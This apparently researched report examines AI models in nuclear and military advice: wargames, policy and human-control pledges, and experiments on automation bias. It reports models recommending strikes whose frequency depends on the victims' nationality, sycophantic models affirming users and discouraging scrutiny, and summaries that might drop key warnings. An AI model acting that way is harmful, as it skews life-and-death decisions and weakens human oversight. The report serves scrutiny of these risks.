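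Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. One of Matlin's concerns is that when models both choose the moves and decide the results, their assumptions about war become the facts of the simulation. The 2024 wargame had this feature because a language model wrote the daily summary of events. Payne's game avoided it by using fixed formulas, though these had their own assumptions. Matlin would still use wargames to look for faults in models that might influence decisions.

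Newer versions have replaced many of the models in these studies. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) publicly presented the nuclear benchmark on 3 December 2026, with results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fitoussi's *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), published before then, informally tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. In its scenario, an enemy is about to kill 1,000 of the leader's civilians. The leader can prevent this only by destroying a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 of the enemy's civilians. The scenario does not describe the strike as nuclear.

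Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American. It struck 13 times when they were French, 21 times when they came from an invented country, and 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but in none when the roles were reversed. With so few runs and a single scenario, the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between 0 and 27 out of 32 is too wide to be chance. Fitoussi found a weaker version of the pattern in Claude Haiku 5.5 and none in Claude Opus 5.5, so a government that tested only Opus would have missed it.

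## What advisory system are AI tools now joining?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a six-page strategy under which the Pentagon aims to give its staff new AI models within 30 days of their public release. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), it was the department's third such strategy in four years. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects" and requires every part of the department to make its data centrally available for AI training and analysis.

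Accounts of the 30-day rule differ slightly. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes an order that the latest models must reach troops within 30 days. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes only a delivery schedule with suppliers that would make this possible. Either way, Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as making the rule "a primary procurement criterion" for models. Officials must also report every month on how quickly they are deploying them. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, wants AI to reach all "two million employees" of the department, so an officer who drafts a paper in the next crisis will probably have a recent language model available.

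Thirty days is little time to find out how a model behaves in a nuclear crisis. By the time Scale AI presented its nuclear benchmark, newer versions had replaced some of the models it covered. The Pentagon can run its own tests in secret, but it would have to do so much faster than outside researchers have.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and gives them 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff can quickly get such models from several companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That description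 fits the memorandum's emphasis, but the text also requires agencies to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable.

The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It ordered a classified annex and an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, both within 90 days. The annex may deal with nuclear matters, but the public cannot check.

Two other clauses concern the companies that supply the models. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) identifies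 this clause as one of the main points for contractors.

The memorandum names no company, but the Pentagon had earlier clashed with Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, over the company's limits on their military use. A supplier that tries to forbid a use now risks losing its contract. It is less clear how the clauses apply to a model that refuses a request because of its training, as some did when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike. The government could treat such a refusal as a product fault or as the company preventing use.

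### Maven and the school at Minab

American forces already use AI on a large scale to find targets for conventional weapons. The best-known system, Maven, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and used software to recognize objects in images. The data company Palantir supplies the current version. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of at least one every 86 seconds, but the work on each target may have taken longer, because many people worked at once and planners can draw up lists in advance.

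One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

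Until it does, nobody outside can divide the blame among the software, the intelligence and the people who used them. But in all the explanations in the press, old intelligence enters the process before anyone approves a strike, and an approver who doesn't know the information is old has no reason to object. If the reports are right, a human made the final decision at Minab without catching the error.

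The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a president would consider one proposal at a time, with senior advisers in the room or on the phone, rather than hundreds of targets in a day. But the intelligence and planning work behind that proposal would be of the same general kind.

### Who has promised human control, and in what words

The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have all said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects their statements. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The statements differ in their wording and in which part of the process they cover.

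| Who and when | Key words | What they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France, 2022 | Human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Advice and execution |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
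| United States, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice and execution |

The American, British and French statement goes furthest, because "informing" a decision includes the advice that comes before it. But it was not written with AI in mind. Shanahan (2025), a retired air force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. In 2023 the State Department put almost the same sentence, now about AI, into a draft declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the published version.

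India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear in Kimball's collection. None of the statements is a treaty, and Kimball complains that the major nuclear powers have never held sustained talks about how each would keep a "human in the loop" in practice.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 1 December 2025. It demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against it and 44 abstained. The United States, Britain, France, Russia,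 Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, not even those that had made much the same promise themselves. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "centralized control over a critical technology", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a broader resolution about military AI. The nuclear-armed states may also have disliked the scope of the nuclear resolution, which covers whole systems of warning and communication, while the promise that the United States and China made to each other covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

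The United States has also rescinded one of the documents behind its promise. NSPM-11 revoked President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". That guidance, published in October 2024, had forbidden agencies to use AI in ways that removed a human from the steps that inform or carry out a president's nuclear decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration made the same commitment in almost the same words, in the national report that the Arms Control Association quotes in *Engaging the Younger Generations*. The policy may therefore be unchanged, but the report is a statement to other governments, not an instruction to American agencies as the Biden guidance was.

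### What American law adds

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense authorization act in which Congress sets defense policy, declares it U.S. policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these safeguards is the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use, which means that a person has to act before a weapon goes off.

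This protects the steps after the president decides but does not cover how the president reaches the decision. The same section expresses Congress's view that, earlier in the process, carefully considered use of AI could strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient, which might reduce the risk to civilians. The section contains no penalty and creates no office to check compliance.

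The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026 seems to have added nothing on AI in nuclear decisions. Two summaries of its nuclear provisions don't mention AI: Liang's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (2026) and FAS's *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* The act does address military AI more generally, with provisions that the policy institute LawAI lists as a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

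The fiscal 2027 bill could go further. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require that operators of autonomous weapons be able to supervise them, step in and take manual control, and that the systems record how they select targets. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

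The committee's draft does not regulate the use of AI in nuclear targeting. A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would have banned that use too. She was one of nine senators who voted against the committee's defense authorization bill, which passed in committee with 18 votes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version and the Senate's was still the committee draft.

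If the ban is enacted in its present form, it will make the narrowest of the promises legally binding. A model could still select which airfields or railroad passes to present to the president.

### What Strategic Command wants from AI

The officers in charge of American nuclear forces have said that AI will help with information and that people will keep authority. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that advanced AI would give "decision advantage", and he saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

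His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM’s mission" because they help analyze and interpret large streams of data. Six months earlier, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedure for deciding on nuclear use. Both statements can be true, because a headquarters can analyze data with AI without connecting the AI to any system that sends orders. Still, this was a large change from 2024, when the command was discussing AI's potential rather than tools its staff already relied on.

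Cotton wants to speed up decisions, but whether speed helps depends on how long the crisis lasts. In a missile attack, the president may have less than ten minutes, so faster analysis leaves more time to think. Most of the historical advice to use nuclear weapons came in crises that lasted weeks, when delay often helped, as it did over Laos in 1961.

### Why the promises leave the earlier steps open

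Shanahan lists the five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine. Force management assigns, trains and supplies the forces. Planning produces the options. Situation monitoring gathers and passes on information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making includes assessment, consultation and the choice itself, and force direction carries out the choice. AI can do much of the planning and monitoring without breaking a promise to keep humans in control of the launch, because that promise applies to the end of the sequence.

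In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, Gerard Smith based his case against the Chiefs' plan on the "grave risk" of retaliation described in the national intelligence estimate. If a language model had summarized the estimate for Dulles, the secretary of state, it could have left that warning out or softened it to "some risk". Eisenhower would still have had complete control over the decision, and every promise about launching weapons would have been kept, but Dulles might never have seen the best argument against the plan.

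Warning crews could also use a model to sort sensor data. Planners drafting options could use one to propose targets, match weapons to them and estimate the deaths. Carl Kaysen's 1961 plan for a limited first strike attracted attention because it came with a low estimate of Soviet casualties. The person or model that supplies such an estimate strongly influences how the choice looks.

The broader American and British wording about "informing" decisions should cover these uses, but it is easy to satisfy, because an officer who reads a model's summary and passes it on is a human involved in informing the decision. The promise does not specify how much of the summary the officer must check or how long the check should take.

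It would also be hard to define where nuclear advice begins. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. Shanahan worries most about material from outside. An analyst might use a language model for a report on a conventional battle, another office might quote the report, and a planner might then rely on it in a paper about nuclear options without knowing that a model wrote the original. He wants leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Senate draft's records of target selection would help with autonomous weapons, but probably not with AI-written text copied into a memorandum.

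The Pentagon is meanwhile planning for more nuclear strike options, which planners have to draft. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that officials were revising the guidance on nuclear use to give more weight to tactical weapons and limited strikes. The Senate committee's bill would authorize two new nuclear weapons for regional use, one launched from the surface and one from the air, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Planners can write a few large plans by hand over several years, but they have a stronger reason to use software for a long list of small strikes, each of which depends on where the enemy's forces are that week.

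### The people these tools will work with

The human staff has changed too. In February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The same day Hegseth announced he was replacing the head of the navy and the most senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Chairmen and service chiefs resisted nuclear use in several of the historical cases, and military lawyers review strike options. The dismissals don't show what the successors would advise, but an officer who has watched several colleagues lose their posts may hesitate to say no as emphatically as Matthew Ridgway did in 1954.

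In May 2025 the White House put dozens of National Security Council staff on leave as part of a plan to shrink the organization. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was by then also acting national security adviser. Henry Kissinger held both posts from 1973 to 1975. Combining them fits poorly with Alexander George's idea of a neutral manager who keeps the debate fair, because the secretary of state is also one of the advocates.

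A smaller staff does not always screen advice less well, because cuts remove people who might propose nuclear use as well as people who might object. In 1954, for example, the Council's own planners brought Eisenhower the idea of an atomic strike at Dien Bien Phu. But the remaining staff still have the same work to do, which gives them more reason to use an AI model for summarizing and drafting.

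Congress has strengthened one part of the nuclear bureaucracy. Liang reports that the fiscal 2026 act made the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials, responsible for developing options to adjust the country's deterrence posture. The act also gave more authority to a new assistant secretary who leads on nuclear policy. The Senate confirmed Robert Kadlec, a health and biosecurity expert, to that post in December 2025. These officials deal mainly with forces and budgets over several years, so they would not replace a crisis staff.

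The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that tests weapons before the services rely on them. The Senate draft would require the director to establish that autonomous and AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

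## Do people check what an AI adviser tells them?

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons offer little protection if those humans don't notice when software misleads them. Psychologists study two ways people misjudge a machine's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, and it could lead a president to act on a false warning of attack. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reasons to trust it, and it could lead the same president to dismiss a correct warning that a strike would bring nuclear retaliation.

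### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task that air defense crews might face. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten more in which they saw each partly hidden aircraft for only 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds, after participants answered, a human analyst or an AI algorithm recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

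Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured from knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more see its limits.

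These percentages measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them, since participants who had made a mistake were right to change their answers when the advice was correct. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that people rely on a machine more when they have less time and worse information.

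Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which anyone who looked carefully could see whether the algorithm was wrong. Of all these rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent and cadets in 3.9 percent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the algorithm was wrong, civilians had about an 18 percent chance of following it and cadets about 8 percent.

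The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but their design can't prove this. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar.

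The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the participant didn't change their answer, which seems to include people who were already right. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, and the cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right without help, so they can hardly have kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 44 percent of all rounds.

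### A false warning of nuclear attack

A student's survey experiment put 113 people in a position more like that of a nuclear adviser. They read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which the student had manipulated.

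In the first four crises, participants learned afterward whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment put the chance of attack at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched the strike, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI badly overestimate the danger in an earlier crisis.

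The groups were so small that a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. The percentages match 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Nobody received the same warning from a human adviser, so the experiment can't show whether people deferred to the machine in particular or would have believed any adviser with a good record.

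The student also ran the test on GPT-4, ten times in each version. In the fifth crisis, GPT-4 never launched in the runs without the AI assessment, but it launched in four of the ten runs in which the assessment had been reliable in earlier crises. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a staff that plans to use one model to check another's warnings should test for this first.

The low launch rate among people who had seen the AI fail suggests a simple form of training, in which staff watch a system go badly wrong before they depend on it. Without that experience, a good record may make people careless. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A nuclear staff might use an AI aid for months without seeing a serious mistake. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, staff who have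 learned the faults of one model may also soon be working with its replacement.

### When soldiers distrust the machine

Military personnel in two other experiments were less inclined to follow AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that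 this is a single study with clear limitations.

The main comparison was between approval rates, which don't measure whether people spotted mistakes, because officers who distrust AI in general will reject its good recommendations along with its bad ones. The participants also knew which information came from a machine. If a staff officer copies a model's assessment into a paper and signs it, readers will take it for a colleague's work and probably trust it more than if they knew it came from a model.

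More detail about the AI's reasoning does not always help. According to Schneier on Security, it led the Israeli participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In one set of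 clips, the trainees decided correctly much less often when the stranger was holding a camera instead of a rifle, so accurate labels could have prevented many mistakes.

The researchers had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore them. A sample of 81 people is also too small to rule out a modest effect. The trainees could see the stranger, while a president considering a nuclear strike would have to rely on what other people reported.

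Distrust of a machine has contributed to at least one disaster. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

An organization can also decide in advance how far its staff should rely on a machine. Israel used software called Lavender to search for suspected fighters in Gaza, and early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think that those reports were probably wrong and that commanders had set the level of confidence they would accept. If so, the operators' own skepticism mattered less than their commanders' rules.

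### Models that take the user's side

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the views its user has shown, makes people less likely to check its advice because they have little reason to question an answer they like. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

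For an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which either took their side or did not. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right, or about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict. The effects were larger, at 62 and 28 percent, in an experiment with 804 people who only read about an invented conflict. In both experiments, participants thought the agreeable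 answers were better and trusted the model more. Adjusting for participants' personalities and attitudes toward AI hardly changed the results.

The agreeable chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. In a crisis, the equivalent would be leaving out the adversary's point of view. A sycophantic model would probably have repeated the mistake Eisenhower and his advisers made about China's aims in 1955.

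A quarrel between friends is very different from a nuclear crisis, and the participants had no staff to contradict the chatbot. A sycophantic model would support a reluctant president as readily as an eager one. Sycophancy would do the most harm when the leader is pressing for nuclear use, as Nixon did in 1972.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other studies that found sycophantic models make their users more confident. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing a model that supported users' views with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenged them. A leader who grows used to an agreeable model may have less patience for advisers who say no, as Ridgway did over Indochina.

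Models can also influence people without flattering them. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that AI can reliably change people's beliefs with either a single message or a longer conversation.

### A machine as devil's advocate

A staff could instead instruct a model to disagree. Groups sometimes guard against groupthink by appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing opinion. People often do this job badly because they don't believe what they are saying, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). The paper also describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues gave the job to a language model in teams that had to predict risks. The model challenged each team's conclusions, and the teams examined the information more carefully without losing control of the discussion. Their decisions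 improved under some conditions.

Disagreeing is harder for people of low rank because they have more to lose. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a model as devil's advocate in groups that included a junior member. One junior participant felt less isolated and said afterward, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior participant thought deciding without the AI would take less energy if the outcome would be the same either way. The paper's hypothesis is that moderate challenge improves a group's thinking, while too much overloads people and makes them less willing to use the tool.

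A model might help a junior officer speak up, but a leader would give its own objections less weight than a senior officer's. The Joint Chiefs whose dissent helped turn Congress against intervening in Indochina had rank, experience and a duty to give advice. A model has none of these, and a leader who finds it annoying can turn it off.

An AI aid can also slow a group down. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, hosted a wargame about Taiwan in which players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. This suggests they were checking the advice, though a missile attack would leave little time to do so.

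### From students to presidents

The closest evidence on senior officers is about their opinions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the US military draws its generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. They read descriptions of a new AI technology that the army was using in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied in the technology's purpose, accuracy, degree of human control and results.

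On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest.

These officers did not trust AI blindly, but their answers may not predict how they would treat a model's assessment in a real crisis. Although Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, its scenario described an army using the technology in war, not a leader receiving advice. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. That is sensible if the main worry is a machine that kills the wrong people, but in nuclear advice a mistake in the intelligence could be just as dangerous.

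None of these experiments measured how presidents, cabinet members or serving generals respond when an AI adviser is wrong. Kahn and colleagues list mid- and late-career officers among the groups researchers still need to test, and suggest laboratory experiments with teams. Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that relatively junior personnel, not White House elites, identify aircraft. That defense is fair, but it is also a reason not to apply their percentages to a president.

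Senior people might check more carefully than these participants did, just as they were more cautious than students in Cold War wargames. But they are further from the evidence. The participants could look at the aircraft, the stranger or the 25 indicators for themselves. A president would usually hear a summary from a briefer, who got it from analysts, some of whom might have used a model. The analysts would have the best chance of catching a mistake, and the results from cadets and trainee officers probably apply better to them than to the president.

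The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds limited the time and hid more of the aircraft, so their results don't separate the two effects. Everyone in the nuclear experiment had the same deadline, so it doesn't show whether people would have checked more with an hour to think.

The Pentagon could run a Cold War-style crisis wargame for senior officials, put a deliberate error in an AI assessment, and see whether any of the players find it.

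## Would AI aids strengthen the screening or bypass it?

The Pentagon is adopting AI faster for planning and intelligence analysis than for nuclear operations. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" for now, and that American forces used AI in Iran to support analysis and planning. This is only partly reassuring, because much of the historical screening also happened during planning and analysis. In 1954, Army officers shelved their own atomic plan for Dien Bien Phu after other sections of the staff had criticized it. An AI aid could therefore make the screening better or worse even if it had no connection to a launch system, and its effect would probably differ from one filter to another.

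### One model behind several advisers

Rival advisers rarely have equal resources. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the Joint Chiefs had large staffs to choose targets and count aircraft, while Gerard Smith at the State Department could only ask the Pentagon to look again for a conventional defense. With an AI aid, Smith might have drafted a plan for one himself. An aid might also have answered Dean Rusk's question about Laos soon enough to be useful. The Chiefs eventually admitted that they would need nuclear weapons to fight China, but not until ten days after Washington heard that a cease-fire was coming. In both cases, though, the State Department's aid would have needed the Pentagon's figures, which the Pentagon might not have shared.

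An AI aid could also search a staff's comments for objections that are dropped as papers are shortened for senior officials. A one-page summary for the president could then include the intelligence branch's disagreement and the reasons for it.

The risk is that every adviser consults the same model. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a recommendation to use nuclear weapons is a bad one, and three people review it separately. Each has a 20 percent chance of missing what is wrong with it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

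0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that all three rely on one model, which misleads all of them in 10 percent of cases. In the other 90 percent they work as they did before. The chance that all three miss the problem becomes

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.008) = 0.1072, or about 10.7 percent.

That is more than 13 times as high. Part of the increase comes from each reviewer getting worse, but the result hardly changes if the model makes each one better. Suppose it cuts each reviewer's miss rate to 10 percent whenever it does not mislead them. Each reviewer then misses 19 percent of bad recommendations overall, slightly fewer than before, but about 10.1 percent still get past all three. An agency that tested its reviewers one at a time would record an improvement. The group would do better than before only if the model misled all three in fewer than about 0.7 percent of cases.

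Computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because its failures are correlated. In the extreme case, institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors, a possibility that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) set out to test on forecasts. Advisers who also think for themselves should make less correlated errors.

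Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Eisenhower's advisers all misread China in 1955, so the 0.8 percent figure is too optimistic for a real government. An AI aid that prompted them to explain how China would carry an invasion force to Taiwan without enough ships might have exposed their shared mistake.

### Asking until the model agrees

Staff review takes time and skilled people, so planners can examine only a few options closely. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues that AI could help them judge how an adversary would react. In a hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20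 percent chance that China does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Under Peters's proposal, commanders would treat the forecast as one input, and people would still make the decision.

Such a forecast could stop a bad plan early. A planner who thought the Hainan strike was safely conventional would see a 12 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. But nobody could check the figure. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that little data on nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. Peters concludes that if models can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. However, there are no past nuclear exchanges between states on which to compare the two.

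*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay's essay for the British defense institute RUSI, makes a more modest claim. Keay thinks AI is valuable for mapping many ways a crisis could develop, and that prediction is the wrong test of it. He ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use tended to occur when a side was about to lose the regional conventional war, well before its survival as a state was in danger. It was usually limited and rarely produced a clear victory.

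Officers who worried about Dien Bien Phu and Khe Sanh were thinking about nuclear weapons in roughly those circumstances, though Eisenhower raised the idea of using them in Korea in 1953, when the front was static. Keay reports that human players in exercises reached similar conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the material Keay gave the model included lessons from wargames.

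Keay also warns that refusing to use AI for analysis has its own risk, since it leaves governments relying on a few crises and small wargames. This is a fair point, because the record has only about ten cases of advice to use nuclear weapons. Keay imagines groups of specialized models working like an enlarged national security staff, with one estimating military effects and another the adversary's perceptions. However, if they were all versions of the same underlying model, the group would be less varied than it appeared.

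Peters and Keay both assume that planners want to know what the model will show. But a user who wants a particular answer can keep asking. If a model recommends nuclear use in one run out of five, as in the earlier example, the chance that it will do so at least once is 67 percent in five runs (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) and above 90 percent in eleven. The user could then attach a favorable answer to a memorandum and leave out the rest.

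An answer selected from several runs is also much weaker evidence than it appears to a reader who does not know about the other runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model recommends a strike in 60 percent of runs when a strike is the best course and in 20 percent when it is not. A recommendation to strike from a single run is then three times as likely when a strike is the best course. But a user who runs the model five times will get at least one such recommendation 99 percent of the time when a strike is the best course and 67 percent of the time when it is not, which makes it only about 1.5 times as likely.

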